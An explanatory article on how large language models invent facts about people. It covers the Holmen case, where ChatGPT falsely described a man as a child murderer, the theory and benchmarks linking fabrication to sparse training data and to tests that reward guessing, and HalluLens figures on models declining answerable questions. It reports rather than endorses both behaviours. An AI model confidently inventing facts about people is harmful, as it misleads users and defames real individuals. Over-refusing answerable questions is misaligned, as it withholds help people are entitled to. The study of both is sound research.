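# Confabulation about people's lives in large language models, and how to measure it

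## What confabulation means when a language model describes a life

Confabulation is false or unsupported detail that a language model states as fact to fill a gap in its information. A language model is a program that generates text, and it underlies chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. When a user asks about a person who has left few traces in public text, the chatbot may reply that it has no information, or it may produce a full biography with dates, jobs and relatives. Researchers and journalists more often call false output *hallucination*, a broader term that many studies apply to every wrong answer a model gives. Some wrong answers about people are simple errors with a traceable source, such as a mistake in the training text or a mix-up of two people who share a name. The word confabulation comes from neurology, and researchers disagree about how much of its medical meaning applies to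 software.

### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian from Trondheim with three sons. He has never held public office or been accused of a crime. When he typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT, he read that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near the family home in December 2020, and that he had received Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder the third. noyb (2025), a non-profit in Vienna that brings data protection cases, reproduced the answer in a complaint to the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet, on 20 March 2025. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, and noyb found that the age gap between the two boys in the story was very close to the real one.

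The complaint relies on the rule in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that personal data must be accurate. noyb asked Datatilsynet to make OpenAI delete the answer and train the model further to give accurate results about Holmen, and suggested a fine. It also argued that Norway should handle the case itself because it considered OpenAI's Dublin office a formality, but the Irish Data Protection Commission now leads the case. PPC Land reports that other European authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to the Irish commission after OpenAI Ireland was formally recognized as the company's European establishment in February 2024. noyb still lists the complaint as pending more than a year and a half after filing, and the last entry in its public log dates from 30 June 2025.

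The origin of the story is less clear than the complaint makes it look. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* lists what outsiders cannot check. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that tied Holmen's name to a murder, which makes a mix-up with a namesake less likely. But noyb released only a screenshot of the one answer, and Holmen had asked about his brother, among other things, earlier in the same chat, so some of the true family details may have come from his own messages. noyb says ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off. It also says the answer appeared in other accounts, but it has published no evidence of this. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and got nothing similar.

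Microsoft's Copilot described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on. The error has an obvious source, because his name appeared in the articles about those crimes. Nobody has found a similar source for the false claim that Holmen committed murder.

### How a model produces a life from training text

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. After many adjustments, the weights reflect many patterns in the text, including facts that it repeats often, but they do not contain a separate record for each person.

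To answer a question, the model runs the same calculation on the user's words, picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI describes its models similarly in a passage that noyb quotes. The training text may include thousands of examples of "was born in" followed by the right year for a famous politician, so the model usually gets the year right. The training text may contain almost nothing about a private citizen of Trondheim, but the model still calculates a probability for every token and has to pick one.

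Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the calculation behind Holmen's answer, but it probably went roughly as follows. A Norwegian name makes Norwegian places more probable. Once the words "tragic event" appear, the text is likely to continue as crime reports usually do, with victims, their ages, a shocked community and a prison sentence of plausible length. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes models that "snowball" in this way, elaborating on a false premise to keep the text coherent. The model could also continue with "I don't know", and how probable that is depends largely on training.

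A model's weights contain no file on each person, so they have no date-of-birth field that anyone could correct. This also explains OpenAI's reply to an earlier complaint. In April 2024, noyb asked the company to correct a public figure's date of birth, and OpenAI answered that it could block such data on certain prompts but could not correct it, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025).

A chatbot with web search fetches pages about a person and adds their text to the model's input before the model answers. ChatGPT gained this ability after Holmen's question, and noyb confirms that it no longer calls him a murderer. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* points out about medical chatbots, so the same model might still produce the story without search. An accuracy figure for a chatbot with search therefore measures something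 different from a figure for the model alone.

### Confabulation in the clinic

In neurology, a confabulation is a false memory that a patient produces without intending to deceive and believes to be true. StatPearls, a medical reference work, lists "honest lying" as a descriptive name for the condition. Clinicians see it most often in Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder, but also after brain injuries and in Alzheimer's disease.

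Most of what these patients report is ordinary. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, put bizarre or fantastic stories at under 5 per cent of the confabulations in the studies they review. Far more often, a patient mistakes a habit or a repeated event for one particular occasion. One man waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day to accompany a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed his own symptoms and sent him along. There was no friend, but the radiologist could not have suspected this without knowing the man's situation. A language model's invented biographies pose the same difficulty, because a plausible false career can be told from a real one only by checking it against a record.

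Clinicians classify confabulations by what triggers them. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces this division to 1901, when Bonhoeffer distinguished dream-like spontaneous stories from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that fills a gap in memory. Kopelman introduced the current terms in 1987. A *provoked* confabulation is a false answer to a question that tests memory, while a *spontaneous* one occurs without such a prompt. Whether these are two separate conditions is still disputed, and Psychiatric Times reports the view that provoked confabulation may be little more than ordinary remembering from a weak memory trace. A chatbot writes a biography in response to a request, so provoked confabulation is the closer parallel.

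The clinical evidence that provoked confabulation is gap-filling is limited, although most writing about language models explains it that way. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) gave amnesic patients a questionnaire in which 15 of the 30 questions concerned things that do not exist, for example "Who is Princess Lolita?". Anyone who answers such a question is filling a gap, because there is nothing to remember. Patients who confabulated spontaneously answered 3.2 of the fake questions on average, compared with 1.1 for the other amnesic patients and 0.8 for twelve healthy controls, but the differences were not statistically significant. The team also measured provoked confabulations by counting false words in the recall of a word list, and patients who produced more of them did not answer significantly more fake questions.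 Schnider and colleagues concluded that an indiscriminate urge to fill gaps does not explain either form of confabulation. The study could easily have missed a real effect, because only five spontaneous confabulators completed the questionnaire and their scores ranged from 0 to 8. Even so, the gap-filling theory remains unsettled for patients, and the claim that models fill gaps "just as patients do" depends on it.

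The method of asking fake questions has lasted better than the theory. In the Confabulation Battery, an interview for patients with memory disorders, 10 of the 40 questions have no true answer. One is "Who is the Italian king?", and the right reply is "I don't know" or that Italy has no monarchy. *Relationships Between Confabulations and Mental Time Travel in Alzheimer's Disease* describes the battery's use with 27 patients. The examiners told the patients to answer only if they were completely sure. They then compared the answers with what relatives and caregivers knew and scored each as correct, wrong or confabulated, counting minor distortions as wrong and major discrepancies as confabulated. Despite the instruction, the patients averaged about 19 confabulations out of a possible 40. A test of a language model needs much the same parts: questions that nobody could answer, an outside record,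 and a rule for separating small errors from inventions.

AI researchers have also applied the clinical idea to healthy people. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses a set of human confabulations, collected by having people answer questions whose answers they did not know. One participant, asked about an American retirement account, made up a flat 15 per cent withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65. The rules were false, although every term in the answer came from the vocabulary of financial regulation.

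### Rival definitions for models

Authors who apply the word "confabulation" to language models disagree about what it covers. An invented example illustrates the differences. Marit Ekeland is a dentist in Bodø who went straight from university to her own practice, and a model writes, "Marit Ekeland spent two years as a ship's doctor before she opened her practice."

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the word most broadly. In its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, confabulation covers false content that a system presents with confidence, roughly what others call hallucination. The sentence about Ekeland counts as confabulation under this definition whatever its cause, even if the model learned the error from a newspaper.

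In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) define the term in a more literary way, as an impulse to arrange the available information into a self-consistent story even where details are missing. The ship's doctor example fits this definition well because two years at sea give a dentist's career an arc, but a wrong birth year on its own fits badly because it tells hardly any story. To support the definition, they scored three collections of dialogue for "narrativity", using a classifier trained to recognise stories. Responses labelled as hallucinated scored higher on average in all three. In FaithDial, they averaged 0.620 against 0.518 for truthful ones, but people wrote the original responses in that collection. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false responses, the gap was smaller, at 0.655 against 0.638. The link between invention and storytelling is therefore weakest in the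 collection most relevant to chatbots. The definition is also hard to use for counting confabulations, because it describes a tendency and gives no rule for deciding whether a given sentence came from it.

*Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) defines confabulation as the fabrication of facts about an entity unknown to the model. Under this definition, Ekeland's two years at sea are a confabulation if the training text held nothing about her, but a false statement about Napoleon is not. The definition roughly fits the situation of most private people. It doesn't settle how to classify false statements about somebody the model has only partial information about. Holmen, with his correct home town and three sons, may have been such a case.

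*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulation by how a model behaves. A confabulation is a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices). For example, when asked in identical words for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The paper excludes errors learned from bad data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, on the ground that these have different causes. Semantic entropy, the measure it introduces, is how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. If a model wrongly calls Ekeland a ship's doctor in one run, an army dentist in the next and a teacher after that, those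 claims are confabulations under this definition. A false career that the model invents for her identically every time falls outside it, even if no source for that career exists.

In October 2026 Kim and colleagues proposed a test that classifies errors in nearly the opposite way to the 2024 paper, though Yarin Gal is an author of both. They ask the model a question in many equivalent wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*, because the knowledge was in the model. If no variant does, and no answer expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. By this test, the wrong answer about sotorasib that the 2024 paper used to illustrate confabulation would be a semantic illusion.

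| What happens when one asks again about Ekeland's early career | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The answers differ and all are wrong | confabulation | confabulation |
| The answers differ and one is right | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| The same wrong answer returns every time | not a confabulation | confabulation |
| The answers differ, all are wrong, and one rewording draws "I don't know" | confabulation | expressed uncertainty |

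The bottom row matters a good deal for biographies. Under the 2026 scheme, a single admission of ignorance in any variant removes the question from the hallucination count. A model could produce a murder accusation against a man for 29 wordings of a question and "I don't know" for the thirtieth, and still be labelled as expressing uncertainty. That label may describe the model fairly, but it doesn't help the man much, because anyone who asks about him sees only one answer.

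Both teams agree that a single count of all wrong answers hides too much. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they also surveyed, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. A published hallucination rate may therefore include answers in which the model expressed doubt.

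### The dispute over the word

One reason to prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" is that to hallucinate is to perceive something that is not there, and a language model that writes about a dentist perceives nothing. Sui and colleagues collect two further reasons from earlier authors. "Confabulation" is more neutral towards people with mental illness and implies no malice behind the falsehood. It also describes what healthy people do when they retell a story and inadvertently add to it.

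They concede in the same passage that both words are analogies from psychiatry and that both make a program sound like a person. A clinical confabulation requires a faulty memory and a person who believes the result. Ordinary reports can easily attribute that belief to a model. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT had given Holmen "a completely false story it believed was completely true", though nothing in the case shows that ChatGPT believed anything. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such metaphors need care, but reply that "hallucination" caught on because it points to a real and important phenomenon, which they try to define more precisely.

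*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) goes much further, calling the correspondence between Korsakoff patients and language models formal rather than metaphorical. It supports this claim with a table, but two of the table's comparisons fail. One matches the patient's belief in the memory with the model's "fluent and confident" output, but fluent text does not imply belief. The other attributes the patient's confabulation to damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure central to memory. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, however, patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides are amnesic but do not confabulate, and those who do confabulate have kept at least part of it.

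A simpler difference is that patients mostly confabulate about themselves, often by putting real events in the wrong place or time. A model that describes Holmen or Ekeland is writing about someone else and has no past of its own to misremember. The closest clinical comparison is the patient who names a king of Italy.

The term "confabulation" can apply to a language model without assuming that the model believes anything, if each part of the definition refers to something observable. Kim and colleagues call a response confident when it does not explicitly express uncertainty, which anyone can check by reading it. They count knowledge as accessible if at least one equivalent wording of a question gets a correct answer, and as a gap if none of the wordings they tried does. Trying more wordings can reveal knowledge that earlier ones missed but cannot create new gaps, so they treat their confabulation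 rate as an upper bound on what the model cannot reach.

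## Why models invent facts about people they do not know

A model with no information about a person could still answer "I don't know", so a gap in the training text only partly explains why it invents facts. Something must also make an invented date or job more probable than "I don't know". One explanation is statistical and concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Another possible cause is the tests that developers use to compare finished models. Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside models that track whether a model recognises a name and partly control whether it answers.

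### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead to false answers even if the training text contained no errors. They distinguish facts that follow a pattern from facts that do not. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can spell well even in sentences nobody has written before. Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's, however many it has seen.

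The proof compares generating statements with sorting them into true and false. Half of the statements to be sorted are true and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are false and picked at random. Any language model can sort them because it assigns a probability to each statement. A statement counts as true if its probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible false statements. The proof shows that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task.

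In the proof, both kinds of sorting mistake lead to false output. A false statement above the cut-off has a substantial probability, so the model will sometimes generate it. A true statement below the cut-off has a less direct effect. Pretraining pushes a model towards *calibration*, which here means that the model gives the statements below the cut-off about the same total probability as they have in real text. If many true statements are below the cut-off, that total is large. But each statement there can have only a tiny share of it, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones (364 wrong dates for every correct birthday), so most of the probability goes to false statements.

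### Counting the facts seen once

How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text leaves out, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and colleagues estimate this number with a method that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species she has caught only once. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is then roughly 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent.

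The corresponding figure for training text is the *singleton rate*, which is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose a text gives people's birthdays ten times: five times for a physicist, three times for a singer and once for each of two dentists. The singleton rate is 20 per cent (two in ten), even though half of the people appear only once.

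The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false and sr is the singleton rate. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the model's calibration error at the cut-off.

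Suppose a training text has 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's date. The singleton rate is 20 per cent. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third, which allows for chance, subtracts 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a false birthday in at least 18 per cent of its responses, and a model with a calibration error of 3 points would do so in at least 15 per cent. The team describes a simple calibrated learner whose rate in this example would be at most 20.1 per cent, so the lower bound is close to what is achievable. If the text had the same singleton rate but only 10,000 examples, the allowance for chance would be 90 points, and the bound would not rule out a rate of zero.

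The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version of the paper, contains the proof, in which the learner memorises every birthday that the text gives, including those it gives only once. The learner makes errors about people whose birthdays the text never gives, and the proof uses the singletons only to estimate how often such people come up. The 18 per cent is an average over questions in which famous people appear as often as they do in the training text. A test of only obscure people would produce a much higher rate.

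The same proof shows that a calibrated model outputs "I don't know" as often as it appears in the training text. If writers who mention an obscure person's birthday admit ignorance 30 per cent of the time, the model abstains 30 per cent of the time and picks a date at random in the other 70. People seldom write that they don't know someone's birthday, so the share in real text is probably low.

### How well the theory fits real models

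The 2025 paper opens by testing models on facts about one of its authors, Adam Tauman Kalai. On 11 May 2025 the team asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. The team also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the paper, describes another chatbot that gave three wrong titles and three wrong dates.

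These examples illustrate the problem well but are weak evidence for the theorem. They concern one man, and the team does not report how often his birthday appears in the training text. In addition, the theorem is about models that have only been pretrained, whereas the chatbots had been through *post-training*, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran an experiment that controlled how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists of film facts. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the rate of false output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The rate rose no higher because the models also became less well calibrated as this share grew, and the bound subtracts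 calibration error.

Miao and Kearns then generated 10,000 fictional biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer, and used them to train two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, language models from 2019 and 2020. The share of facts that appeared only once in the training data ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. The models again invented less when more of the biographies were repeated. Miao and Kearns measured invention in what the models wrote freely, and they warn that a model can complete "[Name]'s birthday is" correctly and still invent a good deal in open-ended writing.

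The theory also implies that a worse-calibrated model can invent less. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times near the end of training, which made the model overconfident about those people. The smallest T5 model's rate of false output fell by roughly 40 per cent. In both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition raised the rate, and early repetition cut it by only 8 to 10 per cent. The link between single mentions and invention seems well supported in these small models, but the effect of deliberate miscalibration depends on the type of model. The initials and affiliations printed by the journal suggest that the paper's reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, two of the theory's authors.

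The theorem suits birthdays unusually well and other biographical details less well. The second term in the bound is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, so the bound is useless for a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer. Many details are also partly guessable. An earlier form of the theory, from 2024, assumed that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for scientific claims, because the structure of a field makes some unseen statements more plausible than others. Biographies have structure too. For example, a dentist in Bodø very likely speaks Norwegian, so a model can get that right even if her name never appeared in its training text.

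The theorem still allows for a chatbot that never invents facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never produce a falsehood if it had only a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. It would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but users don't need an assistant to predict text. Post-training could in principle move a model a long way towards this behaviour.

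### Why guessing pays on a test

The team also argues that models still invent facts after post-training because of how they are evaluated. Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests, and nine of the ten widely used tests the team examined give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so always answering maximizes its expected score. Even a random date for an unknown person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses would typically score two or three points and give more than 990 false birthdays, yet rank above a model that always abstains.

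If a wrong answer loses $L$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)L$ points on average by answering. This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. A random guess at a birthday therefore loses points on average if the penalty is above 1/364 of a point. If the model has partial information, the penalty must be much larger before abstaining scores better.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Average score for a random birthday | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
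|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.003 | +0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | −3.00 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), supplies data on this. It keeps the bound unchanged but puts more weight on incentives, as the new title suggests. It replaces the opening birthday example with an acronym, PGGB, which three chatbots expanded in three wrong ways, and adds experiments with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

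Two OpenAI models show the problem. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent of the questions correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. The older o4-mini answered nearly all of them, getting 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

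The team then added an instruction to each question saying that errors carried no penalty, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose by less than 6 points, to 21.8 per cent, while its errors rose by 56 points, to 76.7 per cent. It had evidently been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. The wording of a test's instructions will therefore probably have a large effect on how often a model invents facts about obscure people.

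In February 2026 the team tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. Fewer answers were wrong, but all four models lost accuracy, with Grok 4 falling from 49 to 36 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 from 37 to 34. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When each wrong answer carried a one-point penalty, however, the safeguard improved every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

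When the questions stated the penalty, the models abstained more as it grew, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

These results show that common tests reward guessing, but the experiments do not measure how much of a particular chatbot's guessing comes from the tests. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. GPT-5-mini also weakens a strong version of the argument, because OpenAI released it even though it has lower accuracy than o4-mini on this test. Developers can evidently sometimes accept a worse score in exchange for fewer falsehoods.

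When a web search turns up nothing useful about a private person, a test that does not penalize errors still rewards the model for guessing.

### What happens when a model reads a name

To learn why the same chatbot refuses to discuss one stranger but writes a full biography of another, researchers have studied the calculations it performs after receiving a name. The singleton rate and the scoring rules don't explain this difference.

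As a model processes text, each stage of the calculation produces a long list of numbers. Researchers look in these lists for *directions*, combinations of numbers that increase when the text has some property. They often find these with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns in a large set. They can then strengthen or weaken a direction while the model runs, which they call *steering*. If the answer changes, the direction plays some part in producing it.

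*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) uses this method to identify directions that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as a person, as one it can recall facts about. Steering with these directions could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. The directions also interfered with the components that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the text, where the model chooses its next word.

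The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, the version before chat training, yet the directions they found controlled refusals in the chat version. The paper's explanation is that chat training made use of an existing recognition mechanism. This connects the mechanism to the statistical account. After pretraining, a model may already carry a signal that it has no facts about a dentist in Bodø, but predicting text does not require it to decline to answer. Post-training can teach the model to refuse when that signal is present, though tests that reward guessing discourage this.

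*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's March 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a similar arrangement. Features (roughly, directions with an identifiable meaning) for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates features for a known answer, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. The model said that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin played chess.

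Ardoin and colleagues built a dataset of different kinds of prompts about unknown entities and used sparse projections, a related technique, to extract directions associated with made-up answers. Steering along these directions changed the model's behavior and, they report, disrupted its other output very little. This suggests that fabrication about unknown people has a fairly specific internal signature, and that developers might be able to reduce it without retraining the model.

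Steering experiments show that a direction can turn a refusal into an invented answer when researchers manipulate it, but they don't show how often it does so when nobody intervenes. The three studies also appeared between November 2024 and November 2025, and their results may not carry over to the chatbots of late 2026, which are much more capable and have had different post-training.

### The half-familiar name

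If recognising a name switches off the model's default refusal, the model would be most likely to invent facts about someone whose name it recognises but whose life it knows little about. The refusal would stay in place for a completely unknown name. A very famous name would also switch it off, but the model would have facts to draw on.

Suppose twenty newspaper articles quote Marit Ekeland, the invented dentist from earlier, on fluoride in drinking water, and none gives her date of birth. A model trained on them might well recognise her name and answer correctly that she is a dentist. If asked for her birthday, it may also treat her as a known person and answer, although the articles give it no basis for choosing among 365 dates.

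Anthropic found a natural case of this when it asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers suggest that the model recognised his name, and that this suppressed the refusal even though it could not recall any of his papers. The wrong titles that the three chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation may be another example. They included "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", so the models evidently had his field right, but nobody has traced the calculation behind those answers.

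The scoring rules also reward guessing about such people. A model with partial information about someone may have a 60 per cent chance of naming the right employer, and at those odds answering raises its expected score even on a test that deducts a full point for each error. The correct details also make the false ones harder to spot. A reader who knows that Ekeland is a dentist, and sees the chatbot say so, has less reason to doubt the date of birth in the next sentence.

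On the statistical account, a base model should invent more the less its training text contains about a person, but on the internal account, a chatbot with a working default refusal should invent most about somewhat obscure people and less about completely unknown ones. A test could distinguish these patterns only if its subjects covered the whole range of fame, because using only celebrities and made-up names would leave out the people for whom the two predictions differ most.

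## Choosing the people and the record to check against

The people a language model is most likely to invent facts about are often the hardest to check, because both the model and the tester have little public text about them. A tester therefore has to choose the people together with the record, meaning the documents or data used to check the model's statements.

### Four kinds of subject

Errors about famous people are easy to catch, but many will be simple errors repeated in the training text, and a model may score well only because it has memorised an encyclopedia.

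People mentioned only a few times in public text are more useful test cases, because a model may well invent the most about half-familiar names. But the tester then has little on record to check the model's claims against.

Hardly any public sources exist on private people such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, so a tester can check most claims only by asking them or their relatives, or by reading their papers. Testing a model on private people also produces new false statements about them, so they should agree to the test beforehand.

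If the tester invents a person, every specific claim the model makes about that person's life is false, and the only right answer is to decline or to say that no such person seems to exist. The tester needs no record to check against, but learns nothing about how the model handles partial knowledge.

| Subject | Possible record | Best answer | Likely kinds of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | encyclopedia, database | the facts | mostly simple errors |
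| Little documented | scattered articles, archives | a few facts, then "I don't know" | errors, mix-ups and confabulations |
| Private | testimony, family papers | usually "I don't know" | confabulations, mix-ups with a namesake |
| Invented | none needed | "I don't know" | confabulations, or facts about a real namesake |

### Tests with invented people

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) evaluates legal research tools partly by asking them what Judge Luther A. Wilgarten contributed to the law. Wilgarten is fictional, so any contribution in the answer counts as a hallucination. The set has only two such questions. A 1989 publication also mentions Wilgarten, so a model may have been trained on text saying that he does not exist.

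*DecoPrompt* (2024) introduces made-up people with a description and searches the answers for phrases such as "no such person". *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (2024) takes names from Wikipedia that are unfamiliar to the model, pairs each with a wrong job and asks for a biography. To test familiarity, the researchers have the model write a biography. Then they remove the name and ask the model who the text is about. These people are real, so a few claims in a supposedly fabricated biography could be true by luck.

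The larger recent benchmarks use invented things. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models about species and medicines they had named by swapping words between real names. They also asked about businesses, events and products with names generated by language models, including a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. They checked the names against databases or a web search, and measured how often each model treated the thing as real. The rate ranged from 6.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-405B to 86.4 per cent for Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o at 42.3 per cent.

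A low rate can also come from a model that refuses nearly everything. HalluLens has a companion set of 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, which the models should be able to answer:

| Model | Treats an invented thing as real | Declines an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% |
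| Mistral-7B | 86.4% | 7.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks far more reliable than GPT-4o when tested only on invented things, but it also declined five out of six questions that it should have been able to answer. A test with invented people therefore needs to include real people too.

These models date from 2024. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested some newer ones on more than 62,000 non-existent terms and entities, including festivals, elections and battles. They made up names by combining pieces of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a public text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Six small open models treated the invented item as real in 16.2 per cent of answers when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, the rate rose from 2.8 to 35.0 per cent on invented terms, but was about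 29 per cent for both questions on invented entities. The wording of a question can evidently change the rate a great deal, though not for every kind of subject.

Even a refusal may contain false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 refusals and found that 17 per cent included false or made-up claims about related subjects.

They also compared invented items with rare real ones, which occur at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, item type and question, refusal rates for invented and rare items correlated at 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented and common items. A tester measuring how often a model refuses can therefore reasonably use invented subjects in place of obscure ones. But Jung and Gonen left people out, and HalluLens has none either. Rates also vary widely by subject. GPT-4o accepted 65.9 per cent of the invented species and medicines but only 18.7 per cent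 of the businesses, events and products, so neither benchmark gives a rate that a tester could apply to biographies.

It is hard to invent a person whom nobody could mistake for a real one. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) shuffles the first names and surnames of registered American voters until the full names match nobody in the voter files, but says the names may still occur in training data. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) screens its names against Wikidata, a free database of facts about notable people and things, but notes that they may still belong to private individuals. Marit Ekeland, the invented dentist in Bodø, would be a risky choice because both parts of her name are in ordinary use in Norway. If a real Marit Ekeland exists, some of the model's claims that are scored as false could be true of her, and others could be libellous.

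Invented names also become less useful once a benchmark is public, because later models may train on pages that list its people as fictional. HalluLens therefore generates new names for each evaluation.

*FAME* (2025) gives each of its fictional actors and directors a record of 20 facts, such as a birthplace, films and awards, in one of five languages. A researcher who trains a model on these biographies, as Miao and Kearns did with their own, knows exactly which facts about each person were in the training data. A model that wasn't trained on the biographies has no information about these people.

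### Which record to use

Wikipedia covers many people and costs nothing to use, but most models have trained on it. Bang and colleagues treat this as an advantage. They define hallucination as a conflict with the training text or the user's input, so they check answers against Wikipedia and avoid live web search. If a dentist moved to a new clinic last month and a model names the old one, the model has not hallucinated by their definition, because its answer matches its training text. A tester measuring current accuracy would count the answer as wrong, and would need a more recent record.

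A structured database such as Wikidata stores facts in separate fields, so a program can quickly check a date of birth. But biographies contain many details that have no field. Wikidata might list Ekeland's profession, but it probably wouldn't record why she chose Bodø.

Private archives hold letters, interviews and trial transcripts that probably weren't in a model's training data. Somebody has to read through them to find the facts. Owners often restrict publication, so other researchers can't easily repeat the check.

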